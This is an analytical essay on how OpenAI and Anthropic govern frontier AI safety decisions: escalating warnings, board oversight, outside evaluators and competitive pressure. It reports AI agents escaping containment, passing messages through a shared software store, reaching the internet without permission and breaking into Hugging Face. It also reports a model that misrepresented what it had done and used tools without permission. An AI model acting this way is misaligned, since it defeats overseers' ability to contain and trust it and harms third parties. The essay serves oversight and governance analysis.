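For the second danger, OpenAI designed a test based on the July attack. It gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The improvement is large, but the test closely resembles an incident that OpenAI had just studied. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, argued about a later model in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*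 that better results on tests that revealed a problem do not necessarily mean the developer has solved it.

OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that it could be released safely. The announcement does not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, so it is unclear whether the committee formally cleared Astra or management made the decision and the committee did not object. A committee has more reason to examine the evidence closely when it must give its consent than when it only has to refrain from objecting.

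### How much the framework slowed the work

Critics are right to question the order in which OpenAI acted, because its framework did not specify the safeguards for a Critical model and the company wrote them while Astra was on hold. OpenAI held back its larger runs "while we established higher bars" for the training environment. The people who wanted to restart the work could therefore influence the standard for restarting it, and outsiders had no earlier version to compare it with. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) added that the new measures were difficult to judge while OpenAI had not published a full technical account of the July attack.

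Still, the company did slow its work. Its largest run was on hold for three weeks after the August finding, and a significant number of Astra workloads had not resumed by 18 August. If the company had wanted to ignore its framework, it could have kept testing until it found a reason to rate Astra only High.

It is harder to say how much of the delay came from the framework. OpenAI had begun slowing its research because of the July attack, before it reached a conclusion about Astra. In the same week as the finding, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security." The two-week pause is particularly weak evidence that the framework caused the delay, since OpenAI dates the pause from the attack. News accounts differ on whether it happened in July or August. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards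 were not a direct reaction to the attack specifically, but it has also cited the attack as one of two reasons for slowing down.

The framework's clearest effects are the steps that OpenAI tied to the finding. It stopped work on Astra that did not meet the stricter controls and extended monitoring to all of the model's tool use. The threshold therefore helped staff decide when to stop work, but did little to help them decide when to resume it. OpenAI probably lost time and credibility as a result.

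### What OpenAI halted in late September

OpenAI made two separate decisions in late September, one about training and one about a release. On Friday 25 September, it disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that within hours the company paused training of its latest models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again. According to a later account, the specific cause was a research model that had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

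On Monday 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model could complete more difficult tasks without help but was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it pressed ahead without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

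*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called this decision a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release the model. Zeff reported that OpenAI would concentrate on making future models safer, which fits a cancellation better than a delay.

Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. Astra's successor did worse on honesty and on staying within its permissions. Good results for one version are therefore weak evidence about the next, even when the two share most of their training methods, so each version needs its own tests and its own decision. A threshold based only on capability would not have caught this problem, which was in how the model behaved.

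It is less clear who made the two decisions. Researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra during internal testing, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar," but this does not establish that Jain made the decision. Beaumont and Condon both attribute the decisions to the company and name no individual. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate had the authority to decide, and the board's committee could have halted the release, though nobody would have needed to use a veto if management agreed with its researchers.

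Barez welcomed the decision not to release the model, but wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had reached it, and independent oversight so that such decisions would not depend only on a voluntary process. OpenAI could meet the first request fairly easily. On the same day, it published guidelines that identify the reviewers of a training run by role and require a dissent report. It could publish a short record of the September decisions in the same form, listing the roles of those who agreed and those who objected, and leave out technical details that an attacker could use.

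OpenAI introduced stricter requirements before it restarted the large run on 28 August, but it had to stop training again within a month. Training resumed in October, after the company had strengthened its offline training environments and used its most capable models to search for ways out of them. Because a run may have to stop again after it is approved, reviewers could give each approval an expiry date, so that staff have to retest the containment before the run continues.

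## Getting warnings to executives and the board

New evidence can reopen an approval only if it reaches someone with the authority to act on it. Directors learn most of what they know about a model from management, and management relies on the staff who read the logs and respond to alarms. At each step, somebody decides whether a finding is worth passing on. If a warning must go through four people to reach the board, and each of them passes on 80% of the warnings they receive, the board hears of only about 41% of them (0.8⁴), even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

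A second route to the board helps if it depends on different people. If the employee who found the problem also writes directly to a director half of the time, the board hears of about 70% of problems. Warnings can also lose their meaning as people pass them up. An employee may report that models keep getting around their restrictions, while executives hear only that engineers have fixed a server fault.

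### What OpenAI's staff knew before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since May. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using a shared software store as a message board. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

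On 27 June an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation set off an alarm in a security tool. The responders on call recognised that the agents were exchanging messages through the store but, as described above, judged that OpenAI did not need to stop the evaluation.

The store crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the store offline, removed the credentials that the agents had been sharing, and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again by 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

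OpenAI says that in early July, neither the message board nor the significance of what the agents were doing with it was apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. But one team had seen the board in May, and the on-call responders had identified it in June. Fixing the flaw and restarting probably looked reasonable to anyone who knew only about the crash. Knowing that agents had also been evading their restrictions for six weeks would have given them good reason to ask whether the agents would find another way around them.

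OpenAI was also slow to learn that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alarm led OpenAI's staff to investigate another evaluation, and at first they saw no link to the break-in. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, including two that Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after the break-in.

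OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An earlier alarm would have helped, but better detection alone would not have solved the problem. The people who received the 27 June alarm correctly identified the source and then let the evaluation continue.

OpenAI has not explained in its report why the responders let the work continue. If they believed the test environment would hold, they needed better information about what had happened in May. If they thought they lacked the authority to stop the work, they needed a written rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company had included essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The criticism is fair, because outsiders can learn from the report which software flaws to fix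 but much less about how to improve the decisions.

OpenAI admitted weaknesses in how it escalated early signs. In its summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that some of these signs "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report, published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have". OpenAI was still reviewing its procedures at the time.

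METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, carried out an independent investigation, but it concerned the models' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the May observation and the June decision, the parts that most need an independent account.

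### What the safety committee knew

Once OpenAI understood the scale of the incident, its teams reported regularly to executives. The company says its investigation and repairs also went through its established safety oversight, which includes the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures. The group wants OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed as staff discovered each incident, and how the committee responded. If the directors knew in early July and raised no objection, they may have needed more time or technical help. If nobody told them, they could not use their power to intervene, and the remedy is a rule about what management must report.

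Directors can't hear about every odd thing an agent does in a test. The observation in May may have looked minor, and a committee that received hundreds of similar notes would soon stop reading them. The break-in that responders found on 5 July was more serious because it affected the systems meant to contain the models. A company could reasonably require management to tell the committee about an event like this within a day, and to explain why restarting is safe before doing it.

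OpenAI has since started writing escalation rules. Staff will have to report certain behaviour according to its severity, including attempts to get round restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which people at OpenAI had seen by June. The company also plans to specify which teams must respond, who can pause the work and who can approve restarting it. These are the right subjects, but the outline OpenAI published in August does not specify when the committee must hear about an incident, a requirement the board could add itself.

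### Scheduled reports and urgent ones

Most boards get their information through regular reports. These are good for showing trends, such as a rise in near misses or overdue safety tests. But management normally chooses what goes into them and can leave out a figure that has become embarrassing. Directors can make this harder by setting the list of measures in advance, so that a missing number is obvious.

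Regular reports are too slow for incidents. Only seven weeks passed between the first observation at OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face, so a quarterly report could easily have arrived after both.

Automatic escalation is faster because a rule replaces part of the judgement. The responders in June had to decide how serious the activity was while they were still working out what it meant. A rule could have required them to report any unauthorised internet access by a frontier model to the safety officer the same day, however serious they thought it was. The safety officer might still have allowed the evaluation to continue, but could more easily have connected the June alarm with the May observation.

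Such rules should also cover repetition. An agent that gets past a restriction may have found an isolated fault, but a second case within a month is evidence that the company's explanation or repair of the first was incomplete. Treating the second event as more serious would have sent OpenAI's June alarm further up the company, even though neither event looked like an emergency by itself.

Alerting executives to suspicious activity produces many false alarms. If staff have to wake an executive for every suspicious log entry, they will avoid classifying entries as suspicious. A company can reduce this problem by letting responders pause a single evaluation without senior approval and by not blaming them if the pause proves unnecessary. OpenAI is building tools that would let responders stop every evaluation of a particular type at once, which should make precautionary pauses quicker.

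### Employees who raise concerns

Employees can notice a danger before any alarm goes off. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried a New York Times story based on the emails. The employees said OpenAI then added no security measures.

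OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting such concerns (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). Employees also said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions on security, while Altman was not deeply involved.

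The two employees had identified a real gap, since OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitors had not been running on the evaluations behind the attack. Their warning reached senior people easily, but it probably failed because those people were trying to meet a release date. Hindsight does make warnings like this look clearer than they were, because executives at a large company hear many worries that come to nothing.

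Another channel to the same executives would not have helped much. A company could require any executive who rejects a written safety warning to record the reasons and send them, with the warning, to the board's safety committee. Executives would keep the authority to reject warnings, which they need, but directors could see the rejected warnings and ask about them.

Anthropic has a more formal system for reporting breaches of its own safety policy. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can report a possible breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Reports about the officer's own conduct can go to a director instead. The officer must also update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends.

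The route to a director is the most valuable part of this system, because the officer helps make the decisions that staff may want to criticise. It would be more useful if it were open to all reports, since staff may think the officer has been too slow to act on a problem without having done anything wrong personally. The system is also meant for breaches of the policy, but some of the most important warnings concern risks that the policy permits. The OpenAI employees who worried about monitoring, for example, may not have been reporting a breach of any rule.

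Anonymous reporting has limits too. If only three engineers know about a flaw, their manager can guess who reported it. Investigators will also struggle to ask follow-up questions if they don't know who made the report. Some laws now protect employees who report serious risks, but staff will believe a company's promise to protect them only if they have seen the company keep it.

### Direct access to directors

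Directors who never meet safety staff may learn about a serious problem by accident. Keach Hagey gives an early example in her biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025). In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. According to Hagey, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, and one of OpenAI's directors found out from an employee rather than from Altman.

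The accounts of this test do not fully agree. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that colleagues had told him about a test in India run without the required approval. Microsoft told the newspaper that the test had not used GPT-4. If Hagey's account is right, the directors had a formal review process and a chief executive who reported to them, but learned only through a chance conversation that somebody had bypassed the process.

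A committee can replace chance conversations with regular ones. In many companies, the audit committee meets the auditors without management present. An AI company's safety committee could meet privately with the people who run evaluations and answer alarms, and choose some of them itself so that management does not select every speaker. Executives may object that junior staff will go over their heads with minor complaints. Directors can address this by asking management to respond before reaching a conclusion, without revealing who spoke to them.

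Some OpenAI employees already had contact with directors. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher, had been talking to board members and senior executives about an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. This informal access depends on mutual trust, which came under strain at OpenAI in the autumn.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two colleagues on its safety staff, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for it. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company gave no specific reasons publicly and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

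The former employees dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He said, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked. Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information to the press in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the safety committee and two other bodies. They wrote that rules for the investigation "were being developed in real time."

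Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information, and it may be unable to publish details about individual employees. But whoever is right, the remaining staff will probably become more cautious about speaking to outside evaluators if people who worked closely with one lose their jobs and nobody explains which rule they broke. The letter describes former colleagues who were already afraid to speak.

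OpenAI could limit this effect without discussing the three cases. It could set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, as requested in the letter, which would also protect confidential information. The safety committee could also review the dismissal of anyone who had recently raised a safety concern or worked with an evaluator. It would need to decide only whether the person's safety work was a reason for the dismissal.

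### Evaluators with employee-like access

Outside evaluators can be more candid than staff because their careers don't depend on the company. Traditionally, the company hands over a model and the evaluator only tests it. On 12 September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators broader access, which Korbak and colleagues describe as continuing and similar to an employee's. Evaluators could read internal documents, talk to staff and look for problems that nobody had thought to ask them about.

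METR's work at Anthropic is the best public example so far of how this can be done. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no payment.

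METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup was due to AI doing the research. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it was quite uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure, a combined index of test scores, gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

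These figures matter because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling in the rate of progress. In its public Risk Report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less definite in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

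The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it gave readers a much firmer impression than the evidence supported. When an estimate is this uncertain, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means almost nothing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

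In May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's earlier report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Directors who read only management's reports would have had to notice the survey's weaknesses themselves.

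In its November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted from the public version most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and allowed METR to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on what was missing.

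That is a reasonable concern, since details of how a company speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything would not have settled the question. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central point and cannot check whether a different evaluator would have read the evidence the same way.

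Confidentiality is no reason to keep the evidence from directors, who already have a duty to protect the company's secrets. An evaluator should be able to give its full findings directly to the board, before management edits them. Its contract should protect its access if it reaches an unwelcome conclusion, because an evaluator that needs the company's permission to return next year has some reason to soften its findings, even if it takes no money from the company. The evaluator also needs several contacts at the company, so that it doesn't lose its source of information when one leaves.

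### Resignations as a late signal

Employees who have given up on internal channels sometimes resign and explain why in public. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged the company's current models to be low-risk.

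David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Robinson's criticism deserves particular attention from directors because Robinson's job involved explaining OpenAI's safety evidence to the public. Still, two resignations are weak evidence of how most safety staff see their companies. Many people with similar knowledge stayed, some because they disagreed with the critics and others perhaps because they hoped to change things from inside or didn't want to lose their shares.

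The safety committee can learn more by interviewing everyone who leaves a safety role, without management present, and asking them all the same questions. One complaint about a rushed test may reflect a personal quarrel, but five similar complaints from different teams would justify an investigation. People who are leaving can often speak more freely than those staying, though by then the decision that troubled them may be months old.

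## Keeping limits when competitors move ahead

An executive may receive a warning, believe it and still go ahead because a rival is about to release a similar model. A company that waits alone loses customers and perhaps staff, while everyone benefits from any gain in safety. If rivals use the time to overtake it, that gain may disappear.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing that acceleration.

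### Why it is hard to wait alone

Suppose that companies A and B have each built a model that needs three more months of safety work. Each can wait or go ahead. The scores in this constructed example combine a company's commercial result with its share of any harm, and higher is better:

| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A scores 3, B scores 3 | A scores 0, B scores 4 |
| **A goes ahead** | A scores 4, B scores 0 | A scores 1, B scores 1 |

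Company A scores one point more by going ahead than by waiting, whatever company B does. B faces the same choice, so both go ahead and score 1, although both would have scored 3 by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait would not solve it unless somebody enforced the promise, because each company would still gain by breaking it.

The result changes if executives take the possible harm more seriously. If going ahead alone scores 2 instead of 4, each company prefers to wait as long as it expects the other to wait, and goes ahead only if it fears the other will. In this version, the companies need reliable evidence about each other more than they need penalties. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they want the industry to slow down together, which fits this version better, although a company that only wanted to hold its rivals back would say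 the same.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a similar race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. The model also includes enmity between teams, which is 0 if they don't mind a rival winning safely and 1 if they consider that as bad as a disaster.

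Armstrong and colleagues found that having more teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader can add precautions only until its rival would rather cut corners and overtake it. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the rival has to accept a level of *s* minus the lead to draw level. The rival values its own win at that level, and values the leader's win at (1 − enmity) × *s*. The two are equal when:

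**Leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)**

When the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.4. If the teams are tied, they take no precautions.

The model assumes a single race in which the first system decides everything and no government intervenes, so these figures are not forecasts. But the model shows why a safety policy that depends on having a lead is weakest when the race is closest. It also suggests that companies should be careful about what they disclose. News of a rival's capabilities may add to the pressure, while good evidence that the rival has stopped to work on safeguards could relieve it.

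### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks at an acceptable level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the promise was always conditional. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of its policy had a much broader exception, which let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate.

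Version 3 removed the promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but the stronger security it once planned to stop governments from stealing its models is now a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

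Anthropic also had practical reasons. It said its models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but it often could not tell whether they had passed them. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, which was not enough to show that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic did not think it could persuade other companies or governments to act on evidence like this. It also cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security for a model's weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

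The argument about competition is serious, and Williams and Freund largely accept it. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive pause. On balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company thought the danger was serious. A Risk Report in which the company admits a high risk but justifies going ahead will not have the same effect.

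Competition also can't explain everything Anthropic left out. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability. Both would be a small burden compared with a pause, and neither would put the company months behind a rival.

Anthropic's procedure for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy makes the policy easier to loosen under pressure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, which the board must approve. The two people who would have to order a pause can therefore also propose removing the rule that requires it. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. If it had to publish looser versions 90 days in advance, it could still relax a limit, but it couldn't do so within a week of a rival releasing a better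 model in order to respond to that release.

### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic kept three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of them apply only to a "highly capable" model, which means one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
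| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary | One careless competitor is enough to cancel the promise |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Anthropic does not have to delay anything |

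Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. In April 2026 it added that it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations, which leaves the decision to its leaders.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead closely resembles Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result, since the company can delay for safety only as long as its lead lasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is close behind, and this promise, its firmest, will seldom apply.

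### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements in a field if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

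The duty to announce the change is the best part of the clause, because it means OpenAI can't quietly lower its safeguards to match a competitor's. Anthropic starts from more modest commitments and adds to them if its rivals are careful, so it may have nothing to announce if they are careless. However, its Risk Reports must discuss whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry.

The condition that OpenAI must remain more protective than its rival would still let it weaken its safeguards substantially. If OpenAI's filters stop 95% of attacks and a rival's stop 50%, OpenAI could lower its own figure to 60% and still meet that condition. The least careful company would in effect set the standard for the others. OpenAI would also have to judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased, but it would be judging itself while under pressure to compete.

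A board could write a narrower clause that sets minimum risk controls that apply whatever rivals do, requires an outside expert to confirm what the rival has released, and ends any reduction in controls after a few months unless the directors renew it.

### How small additions make a large risk

Both companies' policies leave room for the argument that one company's marginal risk is small. Suppose four companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster this year. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. Without the fourth company it would be about 5.9%, so that company adds less than 2 percentage points. Executives at all four companies can truthfully say that most of the danger would exist without them, and nobody takes responsibility for the full 7.8%.

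| Situation | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Three companies, 2% each | 5.9% |
| Four companies, 2% each | 7.8% |
| Four companies, one of which halves its risk | 6.8% |
| Four companies, all of which halve their risk | 3.9% |

If one company halves its risk alone, the total risk falls by only about 1 percentage point, and that company bears the whole burden. If all four do it, the total falls by almost 4 points. The example therefore supports Anthropic's view that the industry needs common rules, but it does not show that a 2% risk from a single company is acceptable.

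The argument also becomes more persuasive as the world becomes more dangerous. If each of the other three companies had a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the fourth company's 2% would raise the total from 48.8% to 49.8%. The risk it adds would fall by almost half, although its own model would be as dangerous as before.

The argument that a model adds little risk when competitors' models are already as dangerous is much sounder for some dangers than for others. If anyone can already download a model that gives full instructions for a particular attack, a second model that gives the same instructions may add very little risk, because an attacker needs only one. But a company's own model is no less likely to escape or sabotage the company's systems just because a rival's model might do the same. Boards could accept the argument for misuse if evidence supports it, and reject it for loss of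 control.

Anthropic requires its board and the Trust to approve decisions that depend heavily on the marginal-risk argument, and it restricts the argument in other ways. If the company considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total.

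### After Anthropic met its research threshold

On 10 November 2026, perhaps sooner than it had expected, Anthropic told investors that it had met its new policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgment largely on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how the company's filings had changed over two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

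The day before the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was not certain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

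Anthropic met the threshold, but its policy commits it to a set of projects rather than requiring it to stop. It will keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It will also pursue ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment systematically, and improve its own search for ways around its safeguards until that search outperforms the outsiders it pays to do the same. It must publish Risk Reports on this work, with outside review.

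Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go much further. At this threshold, it thinks a developer should make a strong argument that neither a state-backed thief nor a malicious employee, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to meeting these standards alone. In November it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied and said more reports would follow.

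Under the earlier policy, a finding like this would have forced the company to show that its safeguards were adequate, pause, or openly use its exception for competitors. Anthropic announced the finding when doing so no longer risked triggering a pause, which gives some support to the argument that the old rule discouraged honesty. For the same reason, however, the announcement was less useful as a limit. Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader would have had to find the announcement in an amended prospectus.

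### The delays announced on 30 November

Twenty days later, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down anyway. News reports disagreed about what it had delayed. Two reported a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*; Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Another reported a pause in releases (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A fourth reported both and gave six weeks as the length of the release delay (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

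The announcement came from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His own wording, which Johnson and StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quote at length, describes three separate delays:

| Stage | What Anthropic did | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of its next model | Delayed it by at least six weeks, from November to January | The company is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
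| Internal deployment of a frontier model | Limited staff use instead of deploying it fully | Further testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused it, which pushed back some launches | Better filters against misuse |

The six weeks therefore apply only to training. Amodei said no incident had prompted this delay, and that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it trained the next generation. The company had found that its filters were not yet good enough for it to release more capable models.

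Several details suggest that the delay in training is a real setback for Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It also planned to set up highly restricted computing clusters and clean its training data. Smaller research projects continued. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which reposted a TechCrunch story, Amodei expected these projects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

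A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of initial training and needed its chips for later stages. Evaluators who work inside Anthropic could answer this by comparing the company's original schedule with how it used its chips and staff, and reporting whether the run started later than planned.

No written rule required the delay. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as current. The company's leaders also decide when they are satisfied, so outsiders will find it hard to tell in January whether the model met the higher standard or its leaders got tired of waiting. Publishing a few of the conditions in advance would help.

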